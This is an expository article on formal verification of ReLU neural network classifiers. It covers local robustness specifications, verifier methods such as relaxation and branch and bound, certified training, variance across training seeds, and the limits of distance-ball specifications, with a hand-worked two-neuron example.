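# Activation patterns as an alternative to distance-based specifications in neural network verification

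## Networks, specifications and proofs

Neural network verification means trying to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input from a stated set. It is a branch of formal verification, in which engineers prove properties of chips and programs rather than relying on testing alone. Formal verification has a long record of success with conventionally designed systems, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call it an open problem for neural networks. Their paper, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, covers a contest that has compared verification programs every year since 2020.

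Any such proof needs a description of the inputs it covers. The usual description is based on distance and includes all inputs that differ from one example by no more than a small amount. Activation patterns instead describe a set of inputs by which of the network's hidden neurons are on and which are off.

### ReLU classifiers

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the grey values of an image's pixels, and assigns it to one of a fixed number of classes. In a feed-forward network, the numbers pass through a sequence of layers in one direction. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed during verification.

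The activation function that matters here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive values and replaces the rest by zero. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, define such a network layer by layer. In slightly different letters, the output of hidden layer i is

h_i = ReLU(W_i h_{i−1} + v_i),

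where h_0 is the input x, W_i is the matrix of the layer's weights and v_i the list of its biases. The last layer computes only the weighted sums, without ReLU, and yields one number per class, the class score. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

N(x)_c denotes the score of class c on input x, and the difference N(x)_c − N(x)_k is the margin of class c over class k. The network predicts class c exactly when all of c's margins over the other classes are positive, so any statement about predictions can be expressed through the signs of margins.

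A ReLU neuron is active on an input if the value entering it is positive, and inactive otherwise. An active neuron outputs that value unchanged, and an inactive one outputs zero. Both operations are linear (strictly, they are affine, since constants may enter, but researchers call them linear). A ReLU network is non-linear only because its neurons switch between the two states.

A constructed example, with weights chosen by hand and no training data behind it, is small enough to check on paper. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons a and b, and two classes A and B:

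a = ReLU(x1 − x2)

b = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

s = a − b + 0.2

Here s is the margin of A over B. The network predicts A when s is positive and B otherwise. At the input (0.5, 0.45), the values entering a and b are 0.05 and −0.05, so a = 0.05, b = 0 and s = 0.25, and the network predicts A. At (0.9, 0.8), the neurons output a = 0.1 and b = 0.7, so s = −0.4 and the network predicts B.

Fixing the state of both neurons removes the ReLUs from the formula for s. If both neurons are active, each ReLU equals its input, so s = (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.2 = 1.2 − 2·x2. In the other combinations, zero replaces the ReLU of each inactive neuron.

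| Neuron a | Neuron b | Inputs on which this happens | Margin s |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 > 1 | 1.2 − 2·x2 |
| active | inactive | x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | x1 − x2 + 0.2 |
| inactive | active | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 > 1 | 1.2 − x1 − x2 |
| inactive | inactive | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 0.2 |

The two diagonals of the unit square divide it into four triangles, one for each case. The margin is linear within each triangle and bends only at the diagonals. Larger ReLU networks have the same structure, with far more pieces and dimensions.

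### Adversarial examples and local robustness

Many trained networks can be made to change their predicted class by altering an input too slightly for a person to notice. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a built-in limit on their sensitivity to input changes, trace the finding to two groups. Biggio and colleagues treated the search for a harmful alteration as a minimisation problem, and used it to evade both neural networks and support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term. Researchers call the search for an adversarial example an attack, whether or not anyone intends harm. Attacks take fairly little computation, but Brau and colleagues point out that such small alterations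 seldom arise by chance. A network can therefore do well on ordinary noisy images and still have adversarial examples very close to each of them.

To rule them out one first has to write down what is to hold, and where. That is the job of a specification. It has two parts: an input condition Φ, which picks out the inputs of interest, and an output condition Ψ, which the network's output must meet on all of them. The network N satisfies the specification if

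for every input x: if Φ(x) holds, then Ψ(N(x)) holds.

Many requirements fit this form. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a small network whose single output O must satisfy O + 2.5 ≥ 0 for all inputs in the unit square. Any input that satisfies Φ but violates Ψ is a counterexample and refutes the specification.

The specification that dominates work on image classifiers is local robustness. It says that the prediction stays the same throughout a small neighbourhood of a reference input x0. If c is the class that the network predicts at x0, then the network is locally robust at x0 with radius ε when

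for every x with ‖x − x0‖∞ ≤ ε, and every class k other than c: N(x)_c − N(x)_k > 0.

The distance ‖x − x0‖∞ is the largest difference between x and x0 in any single coordinate. The input condition thus covers all images in which no pixel value has changed by more than ε, though all pixels may change at once and independently. Mathematicians call this set a ball, although in this norm it is shaped like a cube. For images with values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 2/255 allows each value to change by up to two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

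Definitions differ in the choice of c. Zhang and colleagues take c to be the class the network predicts at x0, whereas Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the correct label. A network that misclassifies x0 can still be locally robust there under the first definition, but not under the second, because x0 lies in the ball and is itself a counterexample.

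### Testing and proving

The two-neuron network predicts A at (0.5, 0.45). With ε = 0.1, local robustness at this point means that s is positive for every x1 from 0.4 to 0.6 and every x2 from 0.35 to 0.55.

A tester can evaluate s at only finitely many points in this square, so infinitely many remain unchecked. Digital images are finite in number, since each pixel has only so many possible values, but there are still too many to test. If each pixel of a 28 × 28 image may stay as it is, go up one step or go down one step, there are 3^784 variants, a number with 375 digits. An attack is more efficient than random sampling, but when it finds no counterexample, one may still exist. Brau and colleagues describe many past defences that looked solid until somebody improved the search.

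A proof covers the whole square at once, without evaluating the network at any particular input. In the square, x1 + x2 − 1 is at most 0.6 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.15, so b is at most 0.15. Neuron a is a ReLU, so its output is at least 0. Hence s is at least 0 − 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.05, and the network predicts A everywhere in the square.

### Verifiers, soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and searches for a proof or a counterexample. If it finds neither, the result is undecided. All three outcomes can occur for the two-neuron network, using only the bounding argument above and a few trial points. At radius 0.1 the argument gives a proof. At radius 0.2 the ball contains the counterexample (0.7, 0.65), where s = 0.05 − 0.35 + 0.2 = −0.1. At radius 0.13 the bound on b rises to 0.21, so the argument shows only that s is at least −0.01, which is not enough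 for a proof. No counterexample exists for the trial points to find either, so the result is undecided.

At radius 0.13, the argument fails because it combines the lowest possible a with the highest possible b, and no single input produces both. The highest b, 0.21, occurs at the corner (0.63, 0.58), where a is 0.05 and the margin is 0.04. Checking each of the four linear pieces shows that the network is locally robust at this radius. In the two pieces with b inactive, s is at least 0.2. With both neurons active, s = 1.2 − 2·x2, which is at least 0.04 because x2 is at most 0.58. With only b active, x1 is no larger than x2, so x1 + x2 is at most 1.16 and s is again at least 0.04.

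A verifier is sound if the specification holds whenever the verifier reports a proof. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with either a proof or a real counterexample. The bounding argument is sound but incomplete, while the search through all linear pieces is both sound and complete. Zhang and colleagues base their own completeness proof on the same fact. Once a verifier has fixed the state of every neuron, the remaining problem is linear and any counterexample the verifier reports is real. The process must stop because the number of neurons is finite. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers of the verifier PyRAT use the word in the same sense when they call their tool complete for ReLU networks. A complete verifier can need a very long time, however, because the number of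 combinations of neuron states can double with every neuron added.

In practice users set a time limit, and a complete verifier that reaches it leaves the question undecided, as an incomplete one might. The competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for an undecided case, and it deducts 150 for a wrong answer.

Verifiers usually receive a specification in negated form, as a query for a counterexample, which is an input that meets the input condition but violates the output condition. If no such input exists, the query is unsatisfiable and the specification holds. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives these queries an exact mathematical meaning in the field's standard file format. This version of the format also allows conditions on the values of hidden neurons, the kind an activation pattern imposes.

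A verification method can be sound in theory while the program that implements it is not. Ladner and colleagues list wrong answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 contest. An unfinished new tool had 955, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on that input. A false proof is harder to catch because the organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance and notice the error only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The contest therefore includes some problems with known answers, and others in which the designers have hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss.

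Rounding is a further source of error. Many verifiers reason as if networks computed with real numbers, but computers round intermediate results to a limited number of digits, so a margin that is barely positive in the proof may not be positive in the running program. Roy and colleagues' format permits real-number reasoning when the person writing a query explicitly asks for it and so accepts the risk.

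### Certified accuracy

Local robustness concerns one reference input. To rate a whole network, researchers repeat the proof attempt for many test inputs and report certified accuracy at a stated ε, without which the figure is meaningless. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and on which a verifier has proved it locally robust at that ε.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of inputs that a network classifies both correctly and robustly, because an input on which the verifier ran out of time counts as a failure even if the network is robust there. Accuracy under attack, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly when attacked, is an upper bound, since a better attack might have succeeded on more of them. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. One of them classifies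 83.54% of 10,000 test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Its certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 is 66.04%, and α,β-CROWN reached no verdict within 1,000 seconds on another 6.58% of the images. The share that is both correct and robust is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62%. At ε = 8/255, a separately trained network of the same design has 57.19% ordinary accuracy but only 35.49% certified accuracy.

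Some publications count all inputs with a proof of stability, whether the prediction is right or wrong. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports this number as the certified rate, alongside verified robust accuracy, which counts only correct predictions. The distinction matters most for inaccurate networks. As Brau and colleagues stress, a proof of local robustness establishes that a prediction is stable, and a network that is confidently wrong at x0 may provably make the same error at all nearby inputs.

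A network's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a verifier can prove about it. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to train ten networks that differed only in their random seed. The networks' accuracy averaged about 99.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for each network, at ε = 0.007 and with five minutes per image. It proved local robustness on an average of 54.3 images per network, with a standard deviation of 28.9 across the ten networks. The exact spread is uncertain because the study used only ten seeds and one small architecture, but it is far too wide to be explained by differences in accuracy.

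## Why small-distance properties are hard to prove

Checking the two-neuron network around (0.5, 0.45) took four cases, one for each combination of neuron states. Larger networks have far too many combinations to check this way, and the number a verifier must consider depends on the unstable neurons. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) define these using bounds. A verifier first computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the value entering each neuron, valid for every input in the region. If l ≥ 0, the neuron passes its value on unchanged throughout the region, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero throughout. In both cases the neuron is stable and behaves linearly. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable, because the bounds do not determine its state.

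Each unstable neuron splits the problem in two, so k of them give up to 2^k linear cases. Thirty unstable neurons can give more than a billion. Some of these cases may not occur in the region, but the verifier has to prove that too. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) give this exponential growth as their reason for adding to the verifier NNV a second mode, which samples inputs and offers only a probabilistic guarantee.

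### NP-completeness

Better programming is unlikely to remove the exponential growth altogether. Katz and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a specification is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly, given suitable evidence. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. A fast algorithm for one would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, cite this theorem to explain why even simple properties take so much computation to prove.

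The problem is in NP because a list of neuron states can serve as a certificate that a counterexample exists. Once all the states are fixed, searching for a counterexample only requires solving linear inequalities, which computers can do quickly.

Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is among the hardest in NP by translating a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "p or q or not r". A simple construction along the same lines gives the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. For the clause above, a neuron computes ReLU(r − p − q). This is 1 when the clause is false, which happens only if p and q are 0 and r is 1, and 0 for every other choice of true and false.

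Inputs could also take values such as 0.5, which stand for neither true nor false. The construction therefore adds the term x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x. This term equals x when x ≤ 0.5 and 1 − x when x > 0.5, so it is zero only at 0 and 1. Let the margin s of class A over class B be the sum of all the terms. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly where the inputs encode a solution of the puzzle. So s is positive everywhere in the unit cube if and only if the puzzle has no solution.

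The unit cube is also the ball of radius 0.5 around the point whose coordinates are all 0.5. A fast and complete test for local robustness would therefore solve 3-SAT fast. The network in this construction has a single hidden layer, so the difficulty does not come from depth. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) proves hardness for one-layer networks and for networks with very restricted weights, and repairs gaps in the original proof.

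These theorems concern the worst case. A particular trained network may be much easier, and practical verifiers depend on that.

### Interval bounds and the effect of the radius

The cheapest way to obtain l and u is interval arithmetic. Suppose a neuron in the first hidden layer has weights w1, …, wn and receives the value z0 at the reference input. Within a ball of radius ε, that value can move up or down by at most

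ε · (|w1| + … + |wn|).

The neuron is unstable if this amount exceeds the distance of z0 from zero. In the two-neuron network, the absolute weights of each neuron sum to 2, and z0 is 0.05 for a and −0.05 for b, so both neurons are stable up to ε = 0.025 and unstable beyond it. In an image classifier, the sum can run over hundreds of pixels. With 784 pixels and an average absolute weight of 0.05, the sum is 39.2, so the value can change by up to 0.39 in either direction within a radius of 0.01.

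The verifier repeats the calculation for the next layer, using the intervals of the first layer's outputs. This is the earlier bounding argument, which can combine neuron values that no single input produces. Das and colleagues point out that the resulting looseness in the bounds compounds from layer to layer.

Around (0.5, 0.45), with ε above 0.025, neuron a outputs at least 0 and neuron b at most 2ε − 0.05. Interval bounds therefore give

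s ≥ 0 − (2ε − 0.05) + 0.2 = 0.25 − 2ε,

which is positive only for ε below 0.125. The true minimum of s, for any radius above 0.05, is 0.3 − 2ε, so the network is in fact robust for every ε below 0.15.

Between the two limits, the network is robust but intervals cannot prove it. At ε = 0.14, intervals give a lower bound of −0.03. Splitting into cases, by the same steps as at ε = 0.13, raises the bound to 0.02, since the largest x2 in the square is now 0.59 and 1.2 − 2 · 0.59 = 0.02.

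A small increase in radius can have a large effect on real networks too. Le and Cao ran α,β-CROWN on their ten MNIST networks at three radii. Out of 100 images per network, it proved local robustness for an average of 81.6 at ε = 0.006, 54.3 at 0.007 and 22.3 at 0.008. Increasing the radius by one third reduced the number of proofs by almost three quarters. Larger balls are also more likely to contain real counterexamples, so looser bounds and more cases explain only part of this drop.

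### Exact solvers

An exact solver treats the network and the negated specification as one system of constraints and searches for an input that satisfies every constraint. Reluplex, one such solver, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Reluplex represents each neuron by two variables, z for its input and h for its output, and at first leaves out the requirement that h = ReLU(z).

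For the two-neuron network at ε = 0.14, the solver looks for a point in the square with s ≤ 0. The simplex method might return the point (0.5, 0.45) with a = 0 and b = 0.2. These values give s = 0 and satisfy every linear constraint, but the network computes a = 0.05 and b = 0 at that point. Reluplex repairs one mismatch at a time by changing z or h, then restores any linear constraints the repair broke. If all mismatches disappear, the solver has found a real counterexample.

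If the same neuron needs repair too often, Reluplex splits the problem into two copies. One copy requires z ≥ 0 and h = z for that neuron, and the other requires z ≤ 0 and h = 0. A copy whose linear constraints contradict each other contains no counterexample, so the specification holds if every copy ends in a contradiction. Because Reluplex splits only on neurons that repeatedly need repair, it can often avoid most of the 2^k cases.

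Marabou, which Katz and colleagues released in 2019 as the successor to Reluplex, uses the same kind of search but does more to tighten the bounds l and u. It tightens them throughout the network before and during the search, and it doesn't need to split on a neuron that becomes stable. It can also divide a query into parts and solve them in parallel.

Mixed-integer programming expresses the choice between active and inactive as a variable d that must be 0 or 1. For an unstable neuron with bounds l and u, the constraints are

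h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

The constraints force h = z when d = 1 and h = 0 when d = 0. A general-purpose optimiser then minimises the margin under these constraints. It first solves the linear problem that results from allowing fractional values of d. If some d comes out fractional, it splits the problem into two cases, d = 0 and d = 1. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses this formulation for smaller networks, after computing tight values of l and u by other means. Zhang and colleagues consider exact encodings too slow to be practical for large networks.

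### Linear relaxation

Relaxation trades exactness for speed. For an unstable neuron, it replaces the bent graph of the ReLU by two straight lines that enclose it:

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), where 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, at z = l and z = u. Every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line.

CROWN, the method behind the family of verifiers that includes α,β-CROWN, starts from the margin and works back towards the input. At each layer it replaces every neuron by its lower or upper line, depending on whether the neuron raises or lowers the margin. In the end only the inputs remain, and the bound has the form

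s ≥ c1·x1 + … + cn·xn + d.

The smallest value of the right-hand side over a ball is its value at the reference input minus ε · (|c1| + … + |cn|). Computing this minimum requires no search, and a graphics processor can compute many such minimums at once.

At ε = 0.14, the value entering a lies between −0.23 and 0.33, and the value entering b between −0.33 and 0.23. Neuron b lowers the margin, so the bound uses an upper line for b and a lower line for a. The bound depends on the slope of the line for a. A slope of 0 gives −0.03, the same as intervals, while a slope of 1 gives −0.145. The best slope, about 0.41, gives −0.009. Because the bound is sensitive to the slope, a refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. At ε = 0.13, where the simple bounding argument was inconclusive, the bound with the best slope proves that the margin is at least 0.01.

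A tighter relaxation can prove many more properties on larger networks. Das and colleagues compared intervals with zonotopes, which also record how the values of different neurons vary together. Their queries let selected pixels take any value and left the others unchanged. On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, intervals proved 13.0% of the queries and zonotopes proved 54.3%.

### The limit of treating neurons one at a time

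The network is robust at ε = 0.14, but even the best slope fails to prove this because of the relaxation itself. The lines h = 0, h = z and the upper line form a triangle, the smallest convex region containing the graph of one ReLU between l and u. At the point (0.59, 0.59), the two triangles allow a = 0 together with b = 0.209, which makes the margin −0.009. The network's actual value of b there is 0.18.

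*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman et al., 2019) tested how much this limit matters in practice by solving the best relaxation of this kind exactly for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. This did little to close the gap between the robustness that faster relaxations could prove and the robustness that attacks failed to disprove, so better slopes alone were unlikely to close it.

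Multi-neuron methods add constraints that link several neurons. In the example, b − a is at most 2·x2 − 1 wherever b is active, so it never exceeds 0.18 in the square. Adding the constraint b ≤ a + 0.18 raises the bound on s to 0.02.

| Method | Lower bound on s at ε = 0.14 | Proves robustness for ε below |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.03 | 0.125 |
| Best relaxation of each neuron separately | −0.009 | 0.135 |
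| Joint constraint on a and b, or all cases | 0.02 | 0.15 |

In a network this small, the joint constraint amounts to the whole proof. In a large network, a verifier can apply such constraints only to selected groups of neurons, because the number of possible groups grows quickly, as does the computation for each neuron added to a group. α,β-CROWN includes methods that generate cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation without excluding any behaviour of the real network.

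### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines relaxation with case splitting to make the search complete. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard algorithm. The verifier starts with a queue containing only the original problem. It takes a problem from the queue and uses relaxation to compute a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, that problem needs no further work. Otherwise, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and adds two subproblems to the queue, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. If the queue becomes empty, the specification holds. As Zhang and colleagues describe, the verifier also checks whether the input behind a negative bound is a real counterexample, and stops if it is.

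For the two-neuron network at ε = 0.14, the first bound is −0.009. Splitting on b is enough to finish the proof. With b inactive, s is at least 0.2. With b active, its output is exactly x1 + x2 − 1, and the lower line of slope 1 for a gives

s ≥ (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.2 = 1.2 − 2·x2 ≥ 0.02.

The verifier has computed three bounds without having to split on neuron a. If it had split on a first, the case where a is active would still have had a bound of −0.009 and needed another split. Verifiers therefore use heuristics to choose the next neuron, and both Marabou and α,β-CROWN can now test candidate splits before choosing one.

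A split also restricts the inputs, since "a is inactive" means x1 ≤ x2. α,β-CROWN uses such conditions when computing its bounds. Kaulen and colleagues' 2025 competition report describes an extension, Clip-and-Verify, that uses these conditions to discard parts of the region and tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. Its developers report that it cut total running time by more than half on one set of problems about the stability of controllers.

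The subproblems form a tree with the original problem at its root. Ren and colleagues list tree sizes from 163 to 2,535 subproblems for five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They observed that the bound usually rises at every step along a branch until it becomes positive, although α,β-CROWN's adjustable slopes sometimes cause a temporary drop. Their method, BMiner, therefore fixes several neurons at once and then searches back for the first point on the branch at which the proof succeeds, because a proof there covers everything further down. On 500 problems, BMiner reduced average verification time by 17% to 30%, and by 44.7% at most. However, if each further neuron doubles the tree, one more neuron adds more time than a 30% reduction saves.

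Zhang and colleagues instead changed the order of the search. Their method, Oliva, first explores subproblems that seem likely to contain a counterexample. In tests on 690 problems, it was up to 25 times faster for MNIST and up to 80 times faster for CIFAR-10. The gains were greatest where a counterexample existed. A proof has to deal with every subproblem, regardless of order.

### The scale of current verifiers

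The verification competition shows which problems researchers consider difficult but within reach. The 2026 contest had 3,618 instances, each a network with a specification and a time limit. The limits totaled 147.5 hours, or about two and a half minutes per instance. Ladner and colleagues describe networks from 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN came first in 2026, as it had every year since 2021. Vibecheck, which a Stony Brook University team developed in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second.

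| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Instances | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 minutes |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 100 seconds |
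| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 10 minutes |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 20 minutes |

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input square into small pieces instead of splitting on neurons. VGG-16 is a full-size image classifier, but some of its specifications allow only one pixel to change.

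The vision transformer benchmark gives a better idea of how hard it is to verify an ordinary ball. Its designers, who also develop α,β-CROWN, reduced the networks to two and three layers to make verification feasible. The networks classify 59.78% and 62.21% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the radius is 1/255, a single step of brightness. The designers also removed images on which an attack succeeded or a simple relaxation already gave a proof. The share of instances a tool solves on such a benchmark therefore measures its performance on selected hard cases, not on ordinary test images.

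Le and Cao concluded from the 2025 results that α,β-CROWN solves the great majority of its instances within five minutes and solves few more after that. An exponential search would produce this pattern, since the remaining instances may need many times as much computation.

### Training networks for verifiability

Another way to make proofs cheaper is to change the network. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network's scores favour the wrong class. Certified training adds a second loss, which it computes from a verifier's lower bounds on the margins over the whole ball. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos describe the original version, based on interval bounds, as minimising

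κ · L_clean + (1 − κ) · L_ver,

where L_clean is the ordinary loss and L_ver the loss from the bounds. Training starts with κ = 1 and a tiny radius, and then gradually lowers κ to 0 and raises the radius to its final value. Large weights widen the intervals and so raise L_ver, which means that training favours networks whose intervals stay narrow.

Intervals are the loosest bounds in common use, yet the most successful training methods rely on them. Two of these methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, make the interval loss less pessimistic. SABR computes intervals for a smaller box inside the ball, placed where an attack has found a high loss. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss on an adversarial example. Neither loss is guaranteed to bound the worst case in the ball, but the final guarantee doesn't depend on this because a complete verifier checks the trained network.

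Das and colleagues' measurements suggest how much such training can help. Intervals proved only 13.0% of the queries on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but 98.9% on a network trained to withstand changes to a patch of the image. On that second network, zonotopes proved 97.6% and no longer had an advantage. The two networks also have different architectures, so training may not account for the whole difference.

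The price is accuracy. According to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, certifiably trained networks generally do far worse on unaltered inputs than conventionally trained ones.

A single pair of figures for ordinary and certified accuracy is a poor measure of a training method, because changing the method's settings can raise one and lower the other. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos therefore ran an automated search for settings at which neither accuracy could be raised without lowering the other. For most methods, they found better settings than the published ones, which suggests that earlier studies had compared poorly tuned versions. With equal tuning, recent methods improved on older ones by less than originally reported, especially at large radii. No method was best throughout, but SABR generally did better when ordinary accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy mattered most.

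### Variation between training seeds

Le and Cao's study of random seeds gives another reason to doubt small differences between published results. Besides the ten MNIST networks, they trained ten to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. All twenty used ordinary training without a certified loss. Training stopped once test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images, so that networks on the same task would be about equally accurate. Both tasks used the same verifier, time limit and number of test images.

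| Images | Radius ε | Average proofs per 100 images | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

The spread in the number of proofs depends on the radius, because networks cannot differ much in this number where the verifier proves nearly everything or nearly nothing. We also cannot tell from a low count alone whether a network has adversarial examples close to the test images or is robust but has so many unstable neurons that the verifier runs out of time.

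Le and Cao compared this spread with the largest improvements in 11 publications on certified robustness, which ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 percentage points. None of the publications reported confidence intervals. The standard deviation on MNIST is far above all the improvements. On the Mars images, the largest standard deviation, 11.8, is significantly above the second-largest improvement, 8.5 points (p = 0.046), but not above the largest (p = 0.17). One weakness of the comparison is that many of the improvements come from networks trained or designed for certification, whose robustness may vary less between seeds than that of ordinarily trained networks. The study is a good reason to report results from several seeds, but it does not show that any particular improvement was due to chance.

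Choosing the seed with the most proofs is not a reliable remedy. Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves and correlated the networks' numbers of proofs on the two halves. The correlation was at least 96.6% at every radius on MNIST, but ranged from 31.1% to 83.4% across six radii on the Mars images. These correlations are imprecise because there were only ten networks and 50 images in each half, and the Mars networks differ less from one another, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Even so, the low values give little reason to expect the best Mars network on one set of images to remain the best on another.

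## What a distance ball leaves out

A proof of local robustness establishes only that a network gives the same answer throughout a ball, not that the answer is correct throughout it. This would be true even if a verifier could prove robustness instantly for any network and any radius. A ball can contain inputs of different classes, although people who use balls as specifications assume that inputs a small distance apart belong to the same class. Inputs of the same class can also lie far outside each other's balls.

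### Different classes inside one ball

An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's prediction although the correct class stays the same. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied the opposite failure, in which a small alteration changes the correct class but not the prediction. They call the altered input an invariance-based adversarial example. In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but networks that training has made too insensitive to such changes still predict 3.

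Here, an input's correct class is the one people would assign to it. For an input x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns x into a recognisable member of another class. Suppose a network classifies x correctly and a verifier proves it locally robust at x for a radius larger than ε*(x). The ball of that radius around x then contains an input from another class, and the proof guarantees that the network wrongly assigns that input the class of x.

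A radius below ε*(x) avoids this, but may leave out inputs a little further away that people would still put in the same class as x. A radius can separate x's class from the others only if every input of that class is closer to x than any input of another class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance with this property for all inputs is as hard as the classification task. Anyone who had such a distance could classify perfectly by copying the class of the nearest labelled example. Simple distances lack the property. In a photograph of a goldfinch, replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 19, but after adding random noise of the same size, the image still shows a goldfinch.

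To see how often this matters, they took 100 random MNIST test images for each type of attack. For each one, a program searched for an image of another digit that came close to it after a small rotation or shift, then used the match to alter the original within the permitted radius. They also altered some images by hand. People then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if more than 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

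| Radius ε | Altered by | Attacks that changed the digit people saw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | program | 21% |
| 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | program | 37% |
| 0.4 | hand | 88% |

They then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4 on the images made for that radius. It agreed with the human labels on 60% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones. People saw a new digit in 88% of the handmade images, so a network that never changed its original, correct prediction would also score 12% on them. The certificate was valid, and the network was wrong because it kept its original predictions within the radius, as certified.

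A radius of 0.4 is very large because it lets every pixel change by up to 102 of the 255 brightness steps. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task for which anyone had trained networks that were robust at such radii. They expect the same conflict on photographs once networks become robust enough at classifying them, but their experiment is not evidence that a ball of radius 2/255 around a photograph contains a second class.

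### Distances between classes

One way to look for a safe radius is to measure how far apart the classes are. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) computed the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these distances for each dataset, next to the radius that researchers typically use for attacks on it. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet.

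| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The SVHN figure for training images excludes three of the 73,257 images, including a duplicate with two different labels. Such errors seem rare elsewhere too. *OCCAM* (2024) reports four duplicates with conflicting labels among 40,000 training images from Tiny ImageNet.

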